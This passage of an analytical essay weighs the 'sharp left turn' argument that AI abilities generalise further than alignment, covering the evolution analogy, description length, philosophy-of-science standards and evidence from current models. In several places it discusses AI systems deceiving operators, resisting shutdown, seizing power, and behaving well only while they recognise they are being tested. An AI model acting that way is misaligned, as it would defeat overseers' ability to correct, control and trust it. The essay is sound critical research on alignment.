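A researcher commenting on the post described an approach that relies on such a difference. Selection acts on an organism's behaviour as a whole, but developers can build an AI that learns a model of the world and a goal separately, then tests plans against both. The researcher thought this would make alignment generalize better than it did in evolution, though not nearly well enough to solve the problem. Someone replied that evolution hadn't selected behaviour directly either, since it built brains that learn different habits from different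 upbringings.

Soares concedes that humans can foresee the difficulties and adjust how they train AI, which gives them a better chance than natural selection had. He says he would still have to explain why current proposals don't look hopeful to him. That explanation would need to consider the proposals one at a time to separate those that might work from those that wouldn't.

### Did selection have a target, and did humans miss it?

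Other critics question the analogy's claims about humans. One reader of Soares's post doubted that selection optimizes for anything definite. Biologists usually measure fitness relative to the rest of the population. Suppose one genetic type multiplies by 1.2 in each generation and another by 1.5. Both are growing, but the first has a relative fitness of 1.2/1.5 = 0.8, so its share of the population will shrink. The standard of comparison changes whenever the environment does or a better type appears, and under some conditions selection doesn't raise a population's average fitness. The reader concluded that fitness, unlike the number of images a network classifies correctly, has various definitions that biologists use for different purposes.

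Another reader answered that even if the landscape keeps shifting, selection still climbs the local slope toward whatever spreads, much as gradient descent follows a local slope. This reply seems sufficient. On any of the definitions, few people organize their lives around spreading their genes.

The claim that humans are a success by evolution's standard is harder to dismiss. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), Jacob Cannell sets the expected score of a typical great ape species at 1 and gives humans more than 10,000. Population figures support him, since there are 8 billion people and perhaps 200,000 chimpanzees, a ratio of 40,000 to 1. He calls the evolution of human intelligence an example of successful alignment. One of Soares's readers argued that nobles consciously planned to extend their bloodlines for much of history, and that using a condom can serve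 fitness because having an unwanted child often doesn't. A commenter on Cannell's post objected that evolution doesn't optimize for the number of copies of a gene.

Both sides can be right, because "do not pursue fitness" may mean that people don't aim at fitness or that they don't achieve it. Soares needs only the first meaning to show that selecting for fitness didn't make it a human goal. But if an AI didn't aim at what its developers wanted and still produced 10,000 times as much of it as they had hoped for, they would have little reason to be dissatisfied.

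Humans' reproductive success may not last, however. Byrnes points out that birth rates in most countries have fallen well below the 2.1 births per woman needed to keep a population stable. If people really wanted to spread their genes, men would pay their life savings for the chance to become sperm donors. The drives that once led people to have many children now also lead them to make video games and social media, and nobody knows what those drives will lead to in another thousand years.

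### What the defenders reply

A critic under Soares's post argued that natural selection is bad at alignment because it never optimized for alignment. A defender replied that this explanation is not enough, because selection never optimized for chess, biochemistry, nuclear physics or landing on the Moon either, and humans learned to do them all. Selection put short-sighted pressure on both what our ancestors could do and what they wanted, but only the abilities spread far beyond their original use, which suggests some difference between abilities and aims.

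This is a good reply, but it supports a limited conclusion. The critic answered that evolution hadn't failed to make people want fitness, because it had never tried. In the human case, "by default" means that nobody worked on alignment, whereas Soares is talking about developers who do work on it but overlook something. The defender agreed that shifting most of the money and talent from abilities to alignment would greatly improve the odds, and the critic accepted that alignment doesn't come by itself. Neither conclusion shows that almost all current research is useless.

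Other defenders expect less of the analogy. Byrnes thinks evolution is fine as an existence proof, a single case that shows something can happen. It refutes the claim that optimizing hard for a target always produces minds that want the target. But beyond such basics, he says, evolution differs too much from the likely training of AGI to show whether a particular method will go wrong. An existence proof also gives no probability, so on its own it can't justify Soares's great confidence in predicting failure.

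Another defence treats human history as ordinary evidence. One defender said he could easily imagine a world in which people have long honoured those who maximize their genetic fitness. If we lived in that world, optimists would surely cite it, so the fact that we don't should count somewhat in the pessimists' favour. Suppose people had a 90% chance of ignoring fitness if optimization rarely instils its target, and a 30% chance if it usually does. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.3 = 3, so someone who began with even odds should now favour the pessimists by three to one.

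Pope's "Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn" implies that the likelihood ratio is 1. Selection worked on genes, and each generation started with new brains that had no concept of fitness. If he is right about the mechanism, people would have ignored fitness whichever theory of AI training is true, so their behavior isn't evidence for either theory. Most readers will probably settle on a ratio between 1 and 3, which is weak evidence from a single observation.

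Some sceptics still suspect that pessimists chose the evolution analogy because it supports their conclusion. One asked whether the analogy predicts anything about AI except doom. It doesn't help explain, for instance, why one variant of gradient descent works better than another, and it seems to have no use in the study of neural networks generally. If engineers never use an analogy in their work, they have less reason to trust it when predicting catastrophe.

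### Byrnes's replacement

Byrnes proposes another analogy that keeps the worry about surprise but doesn't rely on natural selection. He compares the human genome to the code developers write to train a network, and a person's lifetime of learning to the training itself. Evolution then corresponds, at most, to a search over a few settings in that code.

He imagines a demigod called Ev who designs humans in Africa 100,000 years ago and wants each of them to have high fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and innate drives, such as an aversion to pain and a liking for sweet food, and adjusts the design by watching how groups of them fare. Her humans do well. She leaves them alone until 2025 and returns to find them drinking Coca-Cola, taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them, and exploring imaginary landscapes without leaving the house.

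In this story, Ev stands for the programmers and her humans for the AIs. Pope's point about separate training runs is much weaker here, since Ev designed the learning process and its rewards and was still surprised by the result. Animals usually surprise her when something outside them changes, such as the climate, but humans did so by inventing things that changed their own circumstances. Byrnes expects an AI that can keep discovering new options to do the same.

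Byrnes calls questions about whether Ev would be pleased "very stupid", because she is a fictional character and we can give her any original purpose that fits her design. That includes the question of how she would feel if people later replaced DNA with some sturdier molecule. The analogy gives developers reason to expect surprises but doesn't show how bad they will be, so it doesn't assume a catastrophe.

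The weak point of the Ev analogy is Ev's long absence, as Byrnes acknowledges. Developers can test an AI before releasing it and watch it afterward. He doubts that testing can give much confidence about a system that will keep learning, just as knowing people today doesn't tell him what humanity will be like in the distant future. But he says close supervision "really changes the mental image". The analogy therefore holds only for AIs that people leave largely to themselves.

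### Does description length escape the charge?

Ronny Fernandez thinks that analogies with evolution are useful only as illustrations, and doubts that they convinced even the people who use them. He argues instead from description length that human values and corrigibility are much smaller targets than general ability. The objections about genes and culture don't apply to this argument because it doesn't involve natural selection.

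Fernandez's argument also has a gap. He bases his claim that human values take a long time to describe on his practice at finding short descriptions of things, saying that values "just don't seem like the right sort of thing." He is probably right that nobody could describe them from scratch in a few lines, but a network trained on human writing may need only a short pointer to what it has already learned about them.

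In the formal theory, K(g) is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies a goal g, and K(g | w) is the length of the shortest program that specifies g to a machine that already has the knowledge w. Suppose human values would take a million bits to specify from scratch, but the network has learned a million concepts, one of which is close enough to human values. Picking out that concept takes only about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. Picking out "paperclips" also takes about 20 bits, so human values are no longer at a disadvantage because of their long description.

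Developers would still have to supply the 20 bits through training. An example that rules out half of the remaining concepts supplies one bit, so 20 well-chosen examples could be enough. They would fail if some rival concept, such as whatever the developers will approve of, agreed with the right one on every example. That may well happen, but we can't infer it from description length. Fernandez would have to borrow Yudkowsky's point that training can't correct an aim that matches the right one on every training case.

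He also treats the two targets, ability and human values, unequally. He admits that an agent that has to run on a real computer probably doesn't have a short description, but he argues that ideal agency has many rough approximations, any of which would do. Human values may have many acceptable approximations too. If near misses count as hits only for ability, ability will look like a much larger target than values.

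Evolution is an awkward illustration of this argument. "Leave as many copies of your genes as possible" is about as short as a goal can get, yet selection did not instill it in humans. Most children do acquire human values, even though those take much longer to describe. A better explanation for selection's failure is that ape brains had no concept of a gene, so selection could not attach a desire to it. A language model, by contrast, usually has the relevant concepts before anyone trains it to be helpful.

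So the original objection doesn't apply to this argument, which doesn't assume that AI training resembles evolution. But the argument comes close to assuming its conclusion in another way. Human values look hopelessly hard to hit if we measure descriptions from scratch, but they may look easy if we measure from what a trained network knows. Pessimists would have to show that the first measure predicts what gradient descent finds, and researchers could investigate that without agreeing about doom.

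### Invented outcomes, suggestive words and the last step

Some of the pessimists' other comparisons couldn't be evidence. In the OpenMind story, the system deceives its operators because Soares wrote it that way. In the appendix to the book by Yudkowsky and Soares, the dragons grow up to roast their keepers because dragons in fiction are dangerous. Soares also says that chimps follow human cues more easily than squirrels do, but that this doesn't make enhanced chimps any likelier than enhanced squirrels to remove their own hunger drives. He may be right, but nobody has enhanced either animal. These examples explain what he expects, but however vivid they are, they give the reader no new information about AI.

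In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, Soares compares asking AIs to help with alignment to asking humans to breed themselves toward pure fitness at the expense of everything they enjoy. We would certainly refuse because we already have other aims, but the two sides disagree about whether AIs will have aims that conflict with ours.

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, complains that the field's suggestive terms lead people to assume conclusions of this kind without arguing for them. In reinforcement learning, for example, "reward" is a number that determines how the parameters change, but the word makes it sound like something the system wants. Byrnes says that he doesn't want to take cocaine, although his brain would find it highly rewarding, and that any theory that predicts otherwise is wrong. The first premise of the evolution argument has a similar problem,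 because saying that selection "optimized" our ancestors for fitness suggests someone with a purpose that humans then failed to fulfill.

Even if we accept the whole argument, it establishes only that an AI won't pursue exactly what its developers trained it for. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith challenges the step from imperfect motives to catastrophic ones. An assistant that cares a little too much about tidy formatting has imperfect motives, but it would be strange to expect it to kill anyone. Pessimists answer that a harmless quirk may become dangerous once a system has vastly more options, as a taste for ripe fruit did once people could make ice cream. But whether it does depends on how hard the system pursues the quirk and what else it cares about. People with a sweet tooth don't usually seize power to get more sugar, partly because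 they also care about other people.

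## The defence that an early warning may be imprecise

In June 1981, American health officials reported that five young men in Los Angeles had caught a rare pneumonia that normally strikes people with damaged immune systems. They had no name for the underlying disease, which we now call AIDS, and nobody isolated the virus until 1983. Few people would say the officials should have waited for a definition before reporting the cases.

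A defender of the sharp left turn can say the same about Soares's warning. Soares wrote that he hoped to "better point at the problem", so that people entering the field would work on what he considers its central difficulty. A rough threat model can still direct research. Soares used no equation when he asked how a plan to make AI truthful would survive the turn, but the question gave researchers something to investigate.

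### Problems that are easy to state

The health officials already had patients, whereas Adam Shimi, who studies how alignment research produces knowledge, has compared the AI problem to curing a disease that hasn't appeared yet. *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (Shimi, 2022) lists six assumptions that scientists and engineers usually make without noticing and that may fail here. Two of them are that researchers can examine the thing they study, and that they can try something, watch it fail and try again. The Apollo engineers relied on the second when they tested parts of the Saturn V rocket, which kept breaking until they had fixed them. If the first failure of a very powerful AI could leave no chance to try again, researchers can't simply wait until they have one to study.

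This is a good reason to work on a poorly defined problem now. Demanding exactness would also favour problems that are easy to state, whether or not they matter more. If a funder supports only projects with a measurable target, a team that counts how often a chatbot refuses to explain bomb-making will qualify. But a team that asks whether the chatbot would still refuse if it began to learn by itself may be turned down, because nobody has settled what "learn by itself" covers.

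Shimi warns against a more technical version of this mistake, in which a researcher assumes a limit on an AI's abilities because the limit makes a proof possible. Cryptographers similarly assume that an attacker has limited computing power. But Shimi writes that a researcher has "not an argument, just a wish" if they only hope that future AIs will stay below the limit.

Shimi doesn't conclude that vagueness is harmless. He wants researchers to state and debate their assumptions, and says anyone who thinks one of the six does hold should argue for it. The critics have asked Soares for something similar.

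### How a rough concept becomes exact

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap used the word "explication" for replacing a rough concept with an exact one. People could tell warm water from cold long before thermometers, and physicists later replaced "warm" with temperature. Carnap thought the new concept should stay close enough to the old one to do its job, have clear rules for its use, help people state general laws, and be as simple as those requirements allow. It doesn't have to match the old concept everywhere, and zoologists improved on the everyday idea of a fish partly by leaving out whales.

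Carnap also said that before replacing a rough concept, we should make it reasonably clear by giving examples of what it covers and what it doesn't. He warned against thinking that, because a concept is inexact anyway, it hardly matters how we explain it.

Soares partly does this by contrasting humans with chimpanzees, but he offers no borderline cases. It is unclear, for example, whether a system that masters several new sciences and resists shutdown once in a thousand attempts has taken the turn. Soares says that certain levels of ability, reached without a turn, might change his mind, but he describes them only as "hopefully-I'll-know-it-when-I-see-it" thresholds. Krakovna and her colleagues did more of this preliminary work by splitting the claim into parts.

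A rough concept can be very useful, as Charles Darwin's theory of natural selection was. When he published it in 1859, he had no correct account of heredity. Many naturalists assumed that offspring were a blend of their parents. In 1867 the engineer Fleeming Jenkin pointed out that blending would dilute any useful new trait. If an animal with the trait and all its descendants mate with ordinary animals, its young have half of the trait, its grandchildren a quarter, and the tenth generation less than a thousandth. Darwin never found a satisfactory answer. Gregor Mendel had already published the beginnings of one, but biologists overlooked it until 1900.

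In the 1920s, Ronald Fisher, J. B. S. Haldane and Sewall Wright combined Mendel's discovery with Darwin's theory and made fitness measurable as a number. If one variety leaves 1% more offspring than another, the ratio of its numbers to the other's grows by 1% each generation, so it needs about 1,400 generations to go from being outnumbered a thousand to one to outnumbering the other a thousand to one. Nobody could have worked this out from Darwin's book. If naturalists had refused to use the idea of fitness until they could make such calculations, they would have lost more than sixty years of research.

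But Darwin made risky predictions from his theory long before it was exact. In 1862 he examined an orchid from Madagascar that keeps its nectar at the bottom of a tube nearly 30 centimetres long, and predicted that a moth with a tongue about that long lived there. Entomologists described such a moth in 1903. Darwin also wrote that his theory would break down if anyone found a complex organ that could not have formed through many slight changes. His example supports patience with an inexact concept, but Soares still needs to name something we could look for.

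### Aiming at the Moon without calculus

Yudkowsky defended work on poorly understood problems in *The Rocket Alignment Problem* (2018), a fictional dialogue that MIRI published. It takes place in a world with aeroplanes but no calculus or theory of gravity. A sceptic called Alfonso thinks a pilot could reach the Moon by pointing a craft at it and steering along the way. Beth, who works at the Mathematics of Intentional Rocketry Institute, thinks this would fail, though she admits she can't prove it. She also suspects that steering fins may stop working high above the Earth.

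Beth's institute is studying how fast an imaginary cannon on a perfectly round, airless Earth must fire a ball for it to circle the planet forever. Alfonso finds this absurd, because nobody plans to launch people from cannons. But the question isolates something that any Moon mission has to get right. Newton's physics gives the speed in one line as √(gR), where g is the acceleration due to gravity and R is the Earth's radius, or about 7.9 kilometres per second. People who can't solve the cannon problem can't plot a course to the Moon, so it makes sense to start there.

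The dialogue is a good defence of research by people who are still confused, but a poor defence of vague claims, because Beth spends much of it asking Alfonso to be more exact. When she asks what path his craft will take, he answers that it goes from the Earth to the Moon. She complains that people like him have achieved "the safety of nobody being able to prove to them that they're wrong". She asks for a simplified sketch, which needn't be realistic or fully proven but must have a definite enough meaning that its author can't later say he meant something else. She adds that everyone in the field has to meet this standard, which is essentially the one Soares's critics ask him to meet.

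Yudkowsky's readers also know, as his characters don't, that calculus and gravity were the missing pieces. *An extended rocket alignment analogy* points out that theory wasn't enough to reach the Moon. Engineers also needed better fuel, materials that could survive the heat of re-entry, and ways to communicate with the craft, and some of these problems were at least as hard as the theory. One sceptic compared early alignment research to tenth-century Chinese philosophers studying the safety of the Saturn V based on fire arrows. A defender answered that it was more like Chinese mathematicians studying calculus and gravity. We can't tell from the dialogue which of them is right about AI.

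### Why a formal model may be out of reach

Beth had a simplified problem that her colleagues could solve once they had the right mathematics. In *Extinction Risks from AI*, Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson (2024) ask whether there is a similar problem for arguments about AI catastrophe. They examine the hypothesis that virtually any goal will lead to human extinction if an AI pursues it to the extreme. They take no position on whether the hypothesis is true or whether an AI could ever pursue a goal that far.

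The argument they consider has four steps. First, people can't specify their values exactly. Second, an AI with a slightly wrong goal has reasons to disrupt the world, because it can use almost anything as a resource. Third, enough disruption would kill everyone. Fourth, restrictions on the AI will fail if it is powerful enough, because the real world contains so many ways around them.

Kovarik and colleagues then work out what a model must contain before anyone can use it to evaluate each step. They illustrate the conditions with games and thought experiments, some of which appear here:

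| Condition on the model | An example that fails it |
|---|---|
| Its designers tried to make it a reasonably accurate picture of the thing they are studying | Chess, as a model of a war between two medieval kingdoms |
| What people care about is not a basic ingredient of the model | A world where the AI has two actions, labelled "help" and "harm" |
| The AI can alter or dismantle almost everything | A virtual meeting place full of inert furniture |
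| Some outcome stands for human extinction | A racing game where the worst outcome is a crashed boat |
| The AI has at least one way around its restrictions, such as influencing other agents, copying itself, tampering with the restrictions or surprising its designers | An imaginary model of the Earth inside Minecraft |

A simple model of the turn can go wrong in the same way as the world with two actions. The toy model of the attractor argument is easy to solve only because it assumes that nothing corrects the goal (dg/dt = 0). Solving it doesn't show whether gradient descent behaves that way.

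Richer models avoid this fault but are harder to analyse. For a rigorous argument, experts would have to find a nearly optimal strategy for each goal of interest and prove that it is nearly optimal. They have managed this for one form of two-player poker, which has roughly 10¹⁷ possible states. A world of just 100 objects that the AI can switch on or off has 2¹⁰⁰ states, or about 10³⁰, even without people or a way to copy the AI. Some problems with many states can still be solved because their structure is simple, but Kovarik and colleagues report that none of their example worlds that meet one or more of the conditions is open to this kind of proof. Experiments on real systems might require ever more powerful AI. Kovarik and colleagues suggest that the danger, if it exists, may be "invisible to existing scientific methods".

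The "may" in that sentence is needed because the conditions are necessary rather than sufficient, and Kovarik and colleagues don't prove that no manageable model could satisfy them. They allow that researchers might split the question into smaller parts and model each one separately. A world too complicated for proofs could still be used for experiments. Their argument is about an AI that pursues a fixed goal to the limit, while the sharp left turn is about which goals an AI has after its abilities spread. A model of the turn would need a different list of conditions, starting with a training process that shapes the AI's goals without anyone specifying them.

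The paper gives Soares a fair answer to anyone who treats the lack of a formal model as evidence that the danger is imaginary. But if researchers can't build an informative model, neither pessimists nor optimists can cite one to justify their confidence.

### Christiano's alternative

Splitting the question into parts is close to what Paul Christiano recommended under Soares's second post. He suggested that researchers work on the hardest difficulties they can describe concretely, and expect to learn general lessons on the way. He doesn't claim that anyone can foresee every problem. He doubted that Soares's sense of where the hard part lies was precise enough to guide research, because it had so far been tested little against experiments or formal reasoning.

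Another researcher objected that stating a problem concretely and accurately is sometimes the hardest part of solving it. He thought people who work only on the parts they can already describe might never reach the rest. He compared Christiano's attitude to saying we have no idea whether an updated Covid vaccine works until a large clinical trial is complete.

Christiano replied that by "concrete" he meant that people should be able to give examples of a difficulty, explain how it would defeat a particular plan, and change their minds if the explanation turned out to be wrong. He didn't mean "formalized". This is a much lower standard than the one Kovarik and colleagues examine, so the difficulty of building formal models doesn't excuse Soares from meeting it.

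Christiano also said that "sharp left turn" might be a useful name if researchers had looked at many promising plans and seen each one fail for similar reasons that were hard to describe precisely. But he thought existing plans failed in more basic ways that people could describe, and he knew of none that overcame those problems and then failed because of the turn. He argued that if the pattern is real, it should be possible to show it at work in a particular case.

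He illustrated the point with a cryptographer who notices that an eavesdropper could sit between two people and impersonate each to the other. She works on a better way to distribute encryption keys. A critic tells her she is missing the real difficulty, which is that security is hard. The critic is right that it is hard, but she can't do anything with the remark.

A commenter wanted to add a third character to this story, an engineer who builds quantum computers. In 1977, the inventors of the RSA cipher could have tested it against every attack they knew of and still missed the algorithm Peter Shor published in 1994, which would let a large quantum computer break RSA. Christiano's method can miss dangers of this kind. But a warning in 1977 that some unknown machine might break some ciphers would not have told anyone which ciphers to replace. Cryptographers could work that out once Shor had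 described his algorithm.

I therefore think that if there is a 5% chance that Soares has noticed something real, it is worth having a few good researchers try to make his warning concrete. But I wouldn't drop most other plans for failing to address a problem when nobody can yet show that it would defeat even one of them.

### Confidence and hidden assumptions

Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, argues in his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that pessimists are surer than their arguments allow. In the argument he criticises, an AI trained on many different tasks learns that gaining power helps with nearly all of them, and it carries that habit into the real world until it takes over. Amodei thinks that people who call this inevitable mistake "a vague conceptual argument about high-level incentives" for proof. After more than a decade of work on AI systems,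 he believes that neat stories about how training generalises often turn out to be wrong.

This isn't quite the sharp left turn, but Soares relies on the same incentives to explain why an AI would start to resist shutdown. Amodei's worry is also imprecise. He expects AIs to develop strange behaviour for many reasons, and fears that some of it will be persistent and destructive. He writes that "we don't need a specific narrow story" of how this would lead to disaster. He also thinks such failures are especially likely when AIs go from less powerful than humans to more powerful, which is close to the idea of a critical threshold.

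Amodei, however, says the risk is real but denies that anyone can show from first principles that disaster is even probable. He supports laws that make AI companies disclose what they find, but wants stronger and more specific evidence before governments do anything drastic. His company would lose a lot of money from drastic action, which is a reason to check his argument but not to dismiss it.

Vagueness can also make a claim look better supported than it is. Suppose a pessimist gives three incompatible versions of the turn a 30% chance each. They can then be 90% confident that some version is true, but a safety measure that helps in only one of them has just a 30% chance of being useful. A halt to AI development might help in all three, which is part of its appeal. Even then, the 90% depends on the reasons for each 30%, and nobody can examine those reasons until someone has described the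 versions.

In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz replied that Amodei had attacked a straw man. Amodei had said that pessimists secretly assume an AI will pursue a single, narrow goal in a clean, calculating way. Mowshowitz answered that power is useful for almost any set of goals, and that an AI guided by rules or virtues could also see the point of acquiring it. He accepted that current models are psychologically complicated, but expected the complications to disappear as AIs overcome their limitations.

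In the LessWrong discussion of *On the Adolescence of Technology*, a reader quoted Yudkowsky's reply that it makes no difference whether a superintelligence wants one thing or a hundred. The reader argued that this was a conclusion pessimists had carefully defended, not a hidden assumption. To illustrate the argument, suppose an AI has a million units of resources and uses x for clocks and y for paperclips, to maximize 100(1 − e⁻ˣ) + ln(1 + y). The value of clocks rises quickly and then levels off, while the value of paperclips keeps rising slowly. The best plan is to use about 18 units for clocks and the rest for paperclips, even though the clocks contribute about seven times as much to the total.

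So this part of the pessimists' argument isn't vague. But the calculation assumes an AI that maximizes a fixed formula, and Amodei doubts that training produces anything like that. Mowshowitz replies that the complications will fall away. That is a prediction about the same generalization that Amodei considers hard to foresee, and Mowshowitz doesn't say how capable an AI would have to be before it happened.

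### Has the claim gained content since 2022?

The philosopher Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge a theory while people are still changing it. He distinguished a theory's hard core, which its supporters refuse to give up, from a protective belt of additional assumptions, which they adjust when a prediction fails. He called a research programme progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions, some of which come true, and degenerating if they only explain away awkward results.

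In the nineteenth century, astronomers found that Uranus was straying from the path they had calculated. They kept Newton's theory and supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. They predicted where that planet would be, and in 1846 Johann Galle found Neptune within one degree of the predicted position. When Mercury also strayed, Urbain Le Verrier proposed another planet, Vulcan, but nobody ever found it. The two proposals looked equally reasonable in advance, and astronomers could only learn which was right by searching for the planets.

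The hard core of the sharp left turn is the claim that abilities generalize further than alignment. The protective belt includes how fast this happens, by what mechanism and in how many AIs. Soares's allies and sympathizers have both removed content from this belt and added to it. The 2025 restatements allow for slow progress and for many AIs, so they rule out less than the 2022 post seemed to. Byrnes added content by tying the turn to AIs that keep learning by themselves and naming conditions under which his version of the problem would disappear. Karnofsky also added some by proposing research results that should shift his or Soares's views.

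*AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* is more open to refutation than the original post because it makes two further predictions about the order of events. The first is that AIs will be able to help with capabilities long before they can help with alignment. The second is that tools for looking inside networks will probably reveal flaws in a system's design before they reveal that its aims are wrong.

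Amodei's essay bears on both predictions. He reports that AI writes much of Anthropic's code and already speeds up work on the next generation of models. That fits the first prediction, but many people who expect no sharp left turn would have predicted it too. He also reports that Anthropic's researchers altered a test model's internal beliefs so that it no longer thought it was being evaluated, and that it then behaved worse. Such tools helped expose a problem with the model's conduct, which fits the second prediction less well, though they may also have exposed design flaws earlier.

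Soares also wrote in 2022 that AIs would get better at various tests of alignment before the turn, and that this would create a false sense of security. He said so before the results came in, so it isn't an excuse invented to explain them. But optimists also expected better results, so the improvement doesn't favour his view over theirs.

On this record, the claim is not yet progressive in Lakatos's sense. It has gained some content, much of it from people less confident than Soares, but it has no success comparable to Neptune. Lakatos thought critics should be lenient with young programmes, and he set no deadline for them to succeed. Paul Feyerabend objected that without a deadline the test could never justify abandoning a theory. Darwin's successors took more than sixty years to make fitness exact. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years can't ask for that much patience, so they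 more urgently need to find predictions that others can check now.

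## Whether evidence from current models counts

In a footnote to his 2022 post, Soares imagines a reader objecting that he will keep believing alignment is hard even as evidence comes in that it is easy. He replies that he doesn't plan to ignore evidence, but is naming in advance some results he wouldn't count, partly so that he can refer back to the post when people "crow later and request an update". His example is GPT learning to answer moral questions as well as it answers any others, which he considers "not much evidence either way".

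He also admits that, inconveniently for his view, most of the evidence he expected to give advance warning was already available in 2022, so people who were sceptical then will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. He says that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could certain levels of ability that he hopes to recognise when he sees them.

This answers part of the charge that nothing could count against Soares's view. Nobody can accuse him of inventing an excuse after the fact if he said beforehand that good answers to moral questions would prove little. He also said "either way", so he can't count bad answers as evidence for his view.

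The footnote shows that Soares is open to changing his mind, but it doesn't give other researchers a way to test his model. He doesn't say which findings would undermine it, and a technical understanding of intelligence could take decades. If he alone can recognise the levels of ability that matter, only he can judge whether an AI has reached them.

### A threshold that moves

Soares describes the turn as intelligence that is general enough to be dangerous. Suppose a company releases an AI that can do a month of a programmer's work, and nothing terrible happens. A defender of the idea can say that this AI wasn't general enough to be dangerous. If the next model discovers a new drug, again without a disaster, the defender can say the same thing. Each reply may be true. But if the only sign that an AI is below the critical threshold is that it hasn't caused a disaster, no harmless AI can count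 as having passed the threshold, which will rise as models improve.

A doctor would make the same mistake if she claimed that every serious fever is fatal but called a fever serious only when the patient died. She needs a measure of seriousness that doesn't depend on whether the patient dies, such as temperature. If she claims that every fever above 42°C is fatal, one patient who survives a fever of 42.5°C refutes her.

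Ability tests can measure whether an AI has passed the threshold without depending on whether it has done any harm. Before the next models arrive, a defender of the sharp left turn could write down which tasks an AI must be able to do to pass, and what would count as its alignment holding. For example, an AI might pass if a version without safety training can break into most of a set of well-defended simulated networks and run a simulated company for a month. Developers would then order the version with safety training to shut down in thousands of varied situations. If it disobeys with probability p each time, the chance that it obeys n times in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Since 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is just under 0.05, obeying about 3,000 times in a row would be good evidence that it disobeys less than once in a thousand attempts.

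A defender may object that such a capable AI would recognise the tests and behave well until they were over. That is possible, but the defender then has to suggest a different measure, or admit that good behaviour wouldn't count as evidence, even from an AI above the threshold.

Others besides Soares place the real test in the future. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026) that researchers are still working "on easy mode" because their models aren't really superhuman yet. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety organisation, expects that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once they are. Whether a model is superhuman is easier to measure than whether it is dangerous, but models already outdo people at some tasks and not at others, so Leike and Greenblatt would also have to say which tasks matter.

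Researchers can look for the turn after a sudden gain in ability, without waiting for a disaster. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes Anthropic's August 2026 description of an internal model as somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, though the improvement is smaller than the earlier jump from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. If jumps in ability tend to break alignment, Mythos Preview should have behaved worse than the models before it. Yet Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* (2026) reports that Anthropic called it its "best-aligned model" so far. This is some evidence against the strong reading. A defender can say that the jump was too small, but nobody had said in advance how big it had to be.

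### Are current models the wrong kind of AI?

In his 2023 post *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, Thane Ruthenis argues for disregarding current AIs almost entirely because the fear of extinction comes from what we know about humans. People can plot in secret and reason their way to bizarre moral conclusions, and they have often been vicious enemies of others whose values differed only slightly from their own. He expects an AGI to share these traits and to be better at achieving its goals.

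Optimists say there is no evidence of a hidden schemer inside today's language models. Ruthenis agrees, but concludes that these models aren't on the way to AGI. In his view, the properties that make them safe also limit what they can do. Developers could safely make them a thousand times bigger, but the models would never invent a new field of science. He worries that someone will eventually remove the limit with a small change to the design and keep trusting safety results that no longer apply.

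One critic replied that an AI might do its dangerous thinking in text that people can read. The critic saw about a 15% chance that AIs will be able to automate research and development but unable to do any serious planning within a forward pass, the single run through the network that produces each piece of text. Such AIs would have to plan in the text they write. Another commenter thought the chance was much higher.

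The critic also thought "nearly no data" was an overstatement, because researchers can build flawed models on purpose and study them, which should teach them more than watching ordinary chatbots behave well. Ruthenis conceded that the title might not be accurate but mostly stood by it.

Another reader objected to the sharp division between AGI and everything else, and suggested asking how strongly an AI has to pursue its own goals to reach a given level of ability. This is a better question than whether an AI is above or below a threshold, because we can learn part of the answer from every new model. For example, an AI as useful as a language model might have had to be as wilful as a chimpanzee, which people can direct only by offering it things it wants. Instead, language models are much easier to control than animals.

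By 2026, AIs were doing research that bears on Ruthenis's claim. In July, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #178*, an issue of his newsletter, that Anthropic's model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, by finding a counterexample. Ruthenis could reply that solving an old problem isn't the same as inventing a field, or that developers have changed their methods, as he expected, and now rely heavily on rewarding models for completing tasks. Both replies are reasonable, but he didn't say in 2023 which discovery or which change in training would count, so he can move his limit later, as Soares can move his threshold.

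### From "not yet" to "never"

A commenter on Byrnes's essay about the sharp left turn gave several reasons for optimism. Byrnes paraphrased one, uncharitably by his own account, as the claim that there will never be a sharp left turn because there hasn't been one yet.

The commenter answered that he was talking about speed. He had cited an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the computing power needed to train a model rises as the 20th power of the accuracy developers want. At that rate, a 10% improvement takes almost seven times as much computing power (1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7). If this means each model is only slightly better than the last, the methods that keep one model aligned should mostly work on the next.

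Byrnes replied that he meant the transition to AIs that can keep learning by themselves, which doesn't depend on building bigger models. The commenter accepted that we would learn little from current models if there were a real break, but said he would be surprised by a turn without warning if progress stayed continuous.

If we start with no idea how often something fails, and then see it succeed n times in a row, Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) that it fails next time. After eight generations of models without a sharp left turn, the chance of one in the ninth is 10%, and the chance of at least one in the next eight is 8/17, or about 47%. So even if the models are all of one kind, as the commenter assumes, this record doesn't show that a sharp left turn will never happen.

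If the ninth generation learns in a new way, Laplace's rule doesn't apply, and the chance could be higher or lower than the rule gives. Byrnes says what the relevant change would be, but a defender who says only that future AIs will be different has given no reason to set the record aside.

### What good behaviour should do to our confidence

An observation supports a theory only if it was more likely on that theory than on its rivals. One of Barnett's readers used this rule against MIRI's defenders. If MIRI's researchers had grown more confident over the years, the reader argued, they must have seen something that fitted their theory better than the alternatives. Seeing the opposite should have made them less confident, so their theory must have been falsifiable. The reader was puzzled that people who sympathise with MIRI deny this.

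Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that the theory of the sharp left turn is true, and is waiting to see how a new model behaves. They think good behaviour is 90% likely if the theory is true and 95% likely if it is false. If the model behaves well, Bayes' theorem gives their new level of confidence:

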